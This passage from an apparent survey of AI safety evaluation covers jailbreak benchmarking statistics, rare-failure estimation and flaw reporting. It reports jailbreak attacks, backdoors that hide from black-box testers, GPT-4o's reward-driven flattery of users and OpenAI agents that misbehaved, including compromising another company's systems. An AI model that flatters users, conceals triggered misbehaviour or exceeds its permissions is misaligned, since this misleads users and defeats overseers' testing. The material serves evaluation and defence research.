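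Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewords a request with one that wraps it in a fictional scene. Rewording led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and the other attack only one. When both could collect five, rewording trailed by 50 points. For the second comparison, the researchers also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

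Repetition matters for runs without failures too. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 unaltered harmful requests once each, a Qwen3 model acting as judge found no failures. When they sent each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one failure for half of the requests. These results are compatible, because no failures in 50 replies puts an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate per reply, and a rate of 0.7% is enough to produce at least one failure in 100 replies about half of the time. The 50% figure is uncertain because nobody had checked this judge against human labels for the task.

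A report should state whether it counts prompts or replies. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts, although Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt. The card doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

Measurement validity depends partly on the judge. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

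(share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failed attacks it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and miscounts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

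Nguyen and colleagues found a much larger gap with real judges. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had a 96.0% success rate when scored by a judge that only checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when scored by the Qwen3 judge. They read the 50 selected replies from one target, and 31 just translated the request back into English.

The test prompts may also be a poor measure of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that other researchers had used to test for banned political activity. They found only one that a model clearly could not answer without breaking OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

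### Near-duplicate tests

The number 520 comes from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, many of which are nearly the same. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the requests had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had an almost exact copy. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the other, so testing the second adds little evidence.

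Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of similar tests in a group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If the 520 prompts formed groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 274 independent tests, and the rule of three would give a bound of about 1.1% instead of 0.57%. If the results within each group always matched, each group would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, so the 520 prompts would count as only 52 tests. Kaur treats the formula as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for a formal bound.

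Near-duplicates weaken the evidence more in some test sets than in others. *FUSE* (2026) counts 162 effectively distinct queries in a set of 200, so a margin of error that treats all 200 as independent should be about 11% wider. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench that earlier researchers had chosen to remove near-duplicates. A run without failures on those 50 requests gives an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, ten times the bound from treating all 520 AdvBench prompts as independent. The bound that the full set supports is probably between the two.

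### Tests that differ from real use

Even 520 unrelated prompts bound the failure rate only for the distribution they came from. Suppose a model fails on every message in Welsh. If the test set contains no Welsh, the model can pass any number of tests and still fail every customer in a town where people write to it in Welsh. As Kaur points out, a run without failures gives no upper bound on the failure rate in use without some assumption that links the test distribution to the one in use.

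One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than, say, five times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use can then be at most five times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 2.9%. The engineer could check this assumption for features such as language and length, but not for features she hasn't thought of.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. On a measure based on meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. The benchmarks therefore cover a narrow range of requests and don't represent ordinary use.

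This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. The comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could settle the question. Golchin and Wetter argue that the resemblance is poor, because real attackers rarely state a harmful purpose as openly as it is stated in these prompts.

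### Contexts that testing rarely samples

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a tester can misjudge a model that behaves differently in some context. The tester sees only inputs and outputs. The context, which Srivastava calls a *trigger*, has probability ε in testing and a higher probability δ in use. A safe and an unsafe model behave identically outside it, and L is the difference that the context makes to the unsafe model's average loss. After m random tests, the tester's expected error about the risk in use, for whichever of the two models is harder to judge, is at least

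(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

Suppose snow occurs on one in 10,000 test drives but on half of the drives in a mountain town. A safe car never fails, and an unsafe one fails on 20% of snowy drives, so the unsafe car's failure rate in the town is 10%. The chance of meeting no snow in 1,000 random test drives is 90% (0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>), and without snow the two cars' records look the same. An estimate of 5% for the failure rate in the town is then off by five percentage points for either car, and any other estimate is off by more for one of them. Srivastava's formula guarantees an expected error of at least 2.3 points. This minimum is lower than the one this reasoning would give because the formula's proof uses a looser inequality.

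The tester needs about 3/ε random tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the context at least once, where ε is the probability that it occurs in a single test. This is the rule of three rearranged. If the context occurs once in 1,000 tests, the tester needs about 2,996 tests.

A tester who suspects that snow matters can simply test the car in snow. Srivastava therefore gives a separate bound for testers who choose each input after seeing earlier results:

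(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

Here the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, so no strategy finds them faster than guessing. But such triggers are, on average, just as rare in use as in testing, which is why the bound contains ε and not δ. With the numbers from the snow example, the error it guarantees is less than a thousandth of a percentage point, so the result doesn't show that a careful tester must miss a large risk.

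For that, Srivastava needs an assumption from cryptography. The unsafe model misbehaves only when two parts of the input match, and finding a match requires secret information. Someone using the deployed model has this information and can trigger the failure every time. A tester without it has almost no chance of finding a match, however cleverly they choose their inputs. The proof assumes that suitable mathematical functions exist, which is a standard but unproved belief, and that the tester cannot compute the function the model uses to check for a match.

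Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases and don't show that ordinary trained models behave this way. The least realistic assumption is probably that the unsafe model gives no sign of the problem outside the trigger. Real failures often give some sign on nearby inputs. AdaTest used such signs to work from sentences a model handled correctly towards ones it got wrong, and layouts close to the worst ones Shi and colleagues found also had large errors.

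The assumption that a context can be rare in testing and common in use is much more realistic, as ring-shaped groups could be for KataGo. But that weakness was not hidden in Srivastava's sense, because an adaptive attacker found it without access to the network's parameters. The assumption of no visible sign fits better when somebody has trained a model to misbehave in response to a secret phrase, as researchers have done in experiments with *backdoors*.

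## Estimating the rate of rare failures

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is probably below one in a million. A service that answers billions of requests a day could still fail thousands of times a day at that rate. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate very low rates from a few hundred or a few thousand tests.

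### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because an input triggers it only on some of the model's random samples. If D(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use and e(x) is its elicitation probability, then

failure rate = the sum of D(x) × e(x) over all inputs

Suppose the heating company's model always misfiles one message in 100,000 and never misfiles the rest. A model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of misfiling any message has the same failure rate. But sending a message again doesn't help if it always fails, whereas a second attempt nearly always works if the failures are random. An attacker can exploit random failures by repeating a harmful request until the model complies.

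Tests that collect only one reply per prompt miss most random failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

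An automatic judge decided which of the 10,000 replies to each request were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, 63% of requests would appear to get at least one harmful reply, even from a model that never gave any.

### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws tests from a distribution in which failures are common and then corrects for the difference from real use. If q(x) is the probability of input x in the test, each failure gets the weight D(x)/q(x), and

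estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of the failures in n tests

Suppose one message in 10,000 reports a leak using a double negative, and the model misfiles half of these messages but no others. The true failure rate is one in 20,000, and a random sample of 1,000 messages would contain no failures 95% of the time. The engineer instead uses a test set of 1,000 messages, half of which are leak reports with double negatives.

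| | Leak reports with double negatives | All other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real mail | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Failures found | 250 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005 | 0 |

The estimate of 0.00005, or one in 20,000, is correct. This method estimates the total probability of all failures, unlike the search for the most likely failure.

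Importance sampling gives the right answer on average as long as every failing input has some chance of being in the test, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the model also misfiles one in 10,000 of the other messages, for a reason the engineer doesn't know about, so the true rate is about 0.00015. There is a 95% chance that her 500 other messages contain none of these failures, in which case her estimate is a third of the true rate. If they contain one, its weight of 2 adds 0.002, and the estimate is about 14 times too high.

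In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that any red-teaming method can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights. The weights are hard to calculate because nobody knows exactly how likely a customer is to write a particular message that a red-teamer invented.

### Estimating a rate without a failing example

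Importance sampling also doesn't work if the search finds no failing inputs. Wu and Hilton compared it with *activation extrapolation*, which needs no failing inputs and estimates the failure rate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Their models always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the failures were rare only because few inputs caused them.

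They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish words. A "failure" here meant that the model predicted one particular token. For each model and kind of text, they chose 256 tokens that the model predicted at rates between one in 100,000 inputs and one in a billion. They measured these rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

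The researchers tried two forms of importance sampling. One favours tokens that individually push the model towards the target prediction. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together.

The better of the two activation methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts, A and B, and then combines every A with every B. Suppose the model fails only when both parts are unusually large, and each part is unusually large for one input in 1,000. If A and B are independent, the failure rate is one in a million. A sample of 10,000 inputs would probably contain no failures, but it would contain about ten large As and ten large Bs. Combining them gives about 100 failures among 100 million pairs, the correct rate of one in a million. But uncorrelated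 parts can still depend on each other, and then the estimate is wrong.

Both forms of importance sampling scored better than QLD. Wu and Hilton still saw a use for activation methods, because some failing inputs may be too hard to find by any search. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but we can estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

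Parulekar and Liu (July 2026) showed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities, so they can't make this adjustment.

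Parulekar and Liu designed a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and applied it to the unadjusted estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero, while QLD tended to overestimate. They also introduced another activation method, GA-AMLS, which approaches the failure in stages. It keeps the activations closest to the failure, makes altered copies of them, and repeats the process with a stricter cut-off. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million.

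The best method now depends on how much underestimates matter compared with overestimates. When both counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's score also penalises underestimates more. If the true rate is one in a million, it penalises an estimate of one in ten million 4.8 times as heavily as an estimate of one in 100,000.

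QLD overestimates the rates of the rarest failures most. A maintainer deciding whether to release a model might prefer an estimate that errs on the high side, but this uneven error could mislead someone deciding which of 100 failures to fix first.

All these results come from tiny models, random text and single tokens. The reference rates are also noisy, because a token with a rate of one in a billion appeared about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%. Activation methods can count internal states that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence that needs checking against real inputs, not as a safety certificate.

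### Sampling from less aligned copies

When a failure appears in only some of the replies sampled from an input, a tester can keep the input fixed and alter the model. Angell and colleagues calculate the average difference between a model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes, which makes harmful replies more frequent. To estimate the original model's rate of harmful replies, they weight each harmful reply y by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that reply.

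Transluce's propensity bound averages the logarithms of the same ratios. In the earlier example, this gives a bound of 0.0004, while averaging the ratios themselves gives the exact probability, 0.0005.

This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Angell and colleagues also used it to measure the effect of wording. They had a language model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to evade the target's safeguards. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million samples, but the estimate for one rewording was 19%. The estimate for a single wording can therefore be very different from the rate for the same request in general.

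Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behaviour to build the altered model, and a tester may not have any for a very rare failure. In September 2026, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, described a method that trains a copy of the model to fail more and more often:

1. Copy the model and sample 128 outputs for one fixed input.
2. Score the outputs with a signal that can rise before any failure appears. For an agent that might delete important data, this could be the probability of issuing a delete command.
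3. Adjust the copy's parameters to raise the signal, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. Repeat these steps, 300 times in the main tests. Strengthen the penalty if a few outputs have most of the weight, and relax it if the weights are nearly equal.
5. Stop training, sample fresh outputs from the copy, and add up the weights of the failures.

The penalty stops the copy from learning to fail in only one way. A copy that did would fail often but rarely in other ways, so the estimate would usually leave out the probability of those other failures.

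To check the estimates, Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could measure independently. They mostly used harmless stand-ins for failures, such as a particular word appearing in a story of up to 50 tokens. At each step, the original model assigns that word a probability. Adding up these probabilities until the word appears gives an unbiased estimate of its chance of appearing, even from a story that never contains it. For example, if the probability is one in a million at each of 50 steps, the total is 50 in a million. For the rarest words, these reference values had standard errors of around 1%.

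The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For single words with probabilities below one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates from 128 outputs were typically within a factor of about 15 of the reference value. Even including training the copy, the method needed on average less than 1/800 as much computation as ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy.

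The savings were much smaller for combinations of words. When three words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11. For the most common combination, which occurs in 0.66% of outputs, the method was about 146 times less efficient than ordinary sampling. It is therefore worth using only for very rare events.

None of the tests involved a real agent failure. A good signal for such failures may also be hard to find, and if the signal misses one route to failure, the weights can look normal even when the estimate is far too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without training a copy, and periodically move more of the sampling budget to partial replies that look likely to end in failure. This made the estimates more efficient and reliable on safety-related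 tasks.

### Forecasting the worst query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) deals with rare inputs and rare outputs together. Its method measures the elicitation probability of each test query and uses the highest values to forecast the maximum in a much larger set of queries. This can work even if no test query has yet produced a failure, because a query with an elicitation probability of 1% is closer to failing than one with a probability of one in a million.

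They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, 1% has a score of −1.53, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Let S be the share of queries that score above a given level. For many distributions, the theory of extreme values predicts that log S falls roughly in a straight line at high scores:

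log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score that one query in n exceeds, by setting S = 1/n:

log(1/n) = a × score + b

−log n = a × score + b

score = −(log n + b)/a

The equation printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. The tester converts the score back into a probability using p = e<sup>−e<sup>−score</sup></sup>.

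Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries, and the line through the ten highest scores has a = −4 and b = −13. The forecasts are then:

| Number of queries | Score | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.10 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | −1.52 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 7.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.37 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 44% |

The ten highest scores cover only the range between the first two rows, so the other rows are extrapolations. Reversing the sign of b would change the forecast for 100,000 queries from 23% to 99.8%.

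The same line gives the share of queries with an elicitation probability above any chosen level. In this example, it is above 50% for about one query in 1.9 million. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply. That chance can be high even if every query is fairly safe. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance is 63%.

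### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. To save computation, they measured the probability that a model would answer each query with one fixed harmful sentence, instead of sampling replies. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

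The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders for the baseline. If the accuracy rate and the average error cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

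The paper also reports that 86% of forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten, counting only harmful-information forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000.

A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each query and looked for a key word. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast was also above 50% in 75% of cases.

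Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates in such forecasts. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst of the remaining 70%, with good results. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the test was easier than predicting responses to new requests.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who change their methods after seeing the model's replies break this assumption. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. The prediction fails if the temperature changes abruptly below the deepest measurement.

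This can happen even when the distribution stays the same. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss it, while a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten. The line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

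They argue that no forecasting formula can solve this problem when a model's behavior on ordinary prompts gives little hint of how it will handle unusual ones. They instead train the model to make its worst scores follow the line. In a test where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risk about as much as training directly for lower risk did.

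### What estimates and examples each offer a maintainer

Finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use. On a service with a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 failures a day, while a rate of one in a billion means one about every three years. With an estimate of the rate, a maintainer can decide which failures to fix first, or delay a release because of a failure that nobody has seen yet.

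An estimate of a failure rate depends on the inputs people send. If somebody publishes a prompt that triggers the failure, the rate can rise quickly, just as the Go program KataGo could lose more often after the ring attack became public. The old estimate then no longer applies, but the prompt still shows that the failure is possible.

An example is also easier to check than an estimated rate. People can read the output and decide whether it is a failure, whereas an estimated rate of one in a million may mostly reflect the judge's mistakes. The engineer can also change one feature of a failing message at a time to find what causes the error. She can't do this with a forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of 23%, because the forecast doesn't identify the query.

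Importance sampling can provide examples of failures as well as an estimate of their rate, because it has to produce failures to count them. For example, the altered copies that Yang and colleagues trained wrote fairly natural sentences containing the target words. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing, so they study extrapolation instead.

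## Failures met in use and how they are reported to maintainers

Many failures are discovered only after people start using a model. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two such failures in ChatGPT, explaining why its tests missed them and how its staff eventually recognised them.

### A flattering update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this excessive eagerness to please *sycophancy*.

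OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. The new version generally did well on automatic tests of abilities such as mathematics, programming and conversation. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that tracked ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could stop a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

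The only warning came from expert testers on the staff, who spend time talking with each new model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this failure because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures, so a model could score well because of the fault that training had encouraged. If a flattering model does better on such a test than a frank one, a good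 result makes it more likely that the model is flattering users.

OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification for its models already had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

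### Goblins in ChatGPT's replies

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins became visible only across many replies, whereas a user could recognise extreme flattery in a single one. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

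OpenAI did not find these figures especially alarming. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, and a judge that reads replies one at a time would have no reason to call it a failure. The percentages also don't show how common the words were before the increase.

Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff looked at where they occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

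The staff then compared training outputs with and without the creature words for the same task. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. Because the task was the same, this is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit. The evidence for how the habit spread to other personalities is less direct. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it, and the staff found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned the habit from the Nerdy reward and that later training on model-written replies had reinforced it.

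OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to Codex, its programming tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) includes a post by an outside user, Ethan Mollick, who had noticed the odd instruction a day before OpenAI explained it.

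OpenAI could find the pattern because it can measure ChatGPT's replies in bulk. Outsiders usually see only a list of incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. This count doesn't give a failure rate without the number of tasks the agents carried out. The rate would be one case per thousand tasks if they had carried out 19,000, and one per million if they had carried out 19 million. The count also depends on how hard people look for incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models compromised another company's systems during a security test in summer 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

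### A poor report and a better one

Suppose a housing association forwards its tenants' messages to the heating company and can see whether the company's model files each one as urgent or routine. An employee notices a mistake and writes:

> Your AI is ignoring leaks! One of our tenants had water dripping from the boiler and you put it down as routine. This is dangerous and you need to fix it.

The complaint may be justified, but the company's engineer can do little with it. She doesn't have the tenant's words or the date, and she can't tell whether this is a new problem or one she has already repaired. A colleague at the association spends a morning on the company's test page, where large customers can try out messages without calling out a plumber, and sends this instead:

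| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Problem | Messages that ask about a bill and then report a leak go to the routine queue. |
| Exact input | "Could you resend last month's bill? Also, water is dripping from the boiler." |
| Version and settings | Model version 3.2, test page, default settings, November 12, 09:40 to 11:15 |
| Expected result | Urgent, because your published rule says that every leak is urgent |
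| How often it happens | This message: routine in 9 of 10 attempts. Forty new messages of the same kind: 31 routine. The same 40 with the leak first: 2 routine. |
| Who is affected | Of our tenants' last 2,000 messages, 14 asked about a bill and then reported a leak. The model filed 11 of them as routine. |
| Other models | Your telephone assistant filed 39 of the same 40 messages as urgent. We haven't tried other companies' models. |
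| Publicity and contact | We haven't published this. Our repairs desk can answer questions. |

The engineer can now repeat the failure, and she knows from the reordered messages that where a message mentions the leak matters. She also has a rough idea of the harm, since the model misfiled 0.55% of this association's messages for this reason. The rate among her other customers could be quite different, so she still needs to sample their mail.

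The colleague doesn't say why the model fails, and doesn't need to. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted people who send and receive such reports. Academic researchers among them pointed out that an outsider often can't know whether the training data or the system prompt is responsible. A wrong guess presented as fact could mislead the maintainer.

Reports on a large language model need more detail about the settings. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version and how the user accessed it. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers also want the user's location, because laws differ between places. Yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. In the goblin case, a user who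 didn't mention the Nerdy personality would have left out the most useful clue. If a program found the failure, the report should also give the search budget, as Shi and colleagues recommend for world models.

Even a carefully reported failure can be hard to reproduce. If an input produces the failure 5% of the time, a maintainer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 59 attempts. The company may also have changed the model since the report, and users often cannot see the version number. If the report includes a time and a session identifier, the maintainer can look up the original conversation in the logs instead of trying to recreate it.

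### Legal risk and the lack of a common channel

The housing association knows whom to write to and has permission to use the test page, but independent researchers often have neither a contact nor permission to test. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by 34 people from machine learning, law, security and other fields, proposes ways to help them. Longpre and Appel summarise the problem and the proposals in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

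One gap is legal, because a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could cover an ordinary search for failures. Another is the lack of a shared system for reporting findings. Many researchers therefore don't report what they find, or they tell only one developer even though the same flaw often affects others. Shayne Longpre, one of the lead authors, said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) that people either email flaws quietly to the developer, who may never mention them again, or publicise them on social media, and that neither approach ensures that the flaw gets fixed.

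The paper's standard *flaw report* identifies the system and the time, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and lists the policies it violates. Tags help the recipient set priorities. For bad outputs, the paper also recommends stating how often they appear in response to relevant prompts. The maintainer then has an elicitation probability or an attack success rate instead of a single alarming example.

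To reduce the legal risk, the authors want companies to offer a *safe harbour*. A company would publish rules for testing and promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there was evidence of a breach. It would also promise not to close accounts for good-faith testing. The protection depends on the rules, so a company that permits very little testing would protect very few researchers.

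The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, such as developers of similar models, companies that host them and makers of apps built on them. For sensitive flaws, it would also decide how long to wait before telling the public. Software security has had bodies like this for decades, but reports of AI flaws are harder to pass on because companies often build a model into a product without saying so publicly.

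### Two hundred reports on one model

In August 2024, a large public exercise tested how flaw reporting might work. The AI Village, a group that runs events at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, had organised a simpler exercise in 2023, in which about 2,200 people tried to make eight language models break their own rules, according to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024). The group's founder, Sven Cattell, told Axios that reports of single instances don't identify the underlying reason for a failure.

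*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had proposed a procedure for the new exercise to test. The maintainer first checks that the submitted inputs and outputs support the report, then decides whether the behaviour violates the model's stated purpose. The maintainer can reject a report if its examples are a biased selection and a fair sample would show no violation. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel.

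*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event in which 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a filter that screens for harmful requests and replies. Participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Reviewers from the institute and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the model card, a document describing what the model is for and how well it works. The organisers had deliberately included claims in the card that no model could meet.

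Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough, most often because the participant had shown another example of a known weakness rather than a systematic failure. One working attack proves a vulnerability in ordinary software, but the reviewers argued that one bad reply is not enough for a model whose replies vary randomly, because it may come from selecting an unlucky sample.

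This standard caused the main dispute of the event. A security engineer submitted a series of *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and was frustrated when the reviewers rejected them. The organisers then introduced two prizes, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller prize, so at the end of the first day the organisers made jailbreaks eligible only for the larger one. The engineer was frustrated again, but after talking with the reviewers he produced broader demonstrations. He earned $2,350, including two $500 prizes and $1,000 for the best body of work.

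McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is only one case, but it suggests a maintainer can teach reporters to provide better evidence if somebody has time to talk to them. The software also recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide their unsuccessful attempts. Reviewers who spot-checked the data found several reports whose arguments didn't match it.

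Other disagreements were about what counted as a failure. Sometimes a reply was harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and nobody could tell from the prompt whether they did. A picture or description of a religious figure might be illegal in one country and celebrated in another. Reviewers needed legal experts for some reports, and for others they had to find out whether certain chemical formulas were dangerous.

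It was also unclear which component had failed. While processing reports, the reviewers discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a problem, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of replacing the reply with a guaranteed refusal. Many reports therefore reflected this setup, which participants could not see, as well as the behaviour of OLMo or WildGuard.

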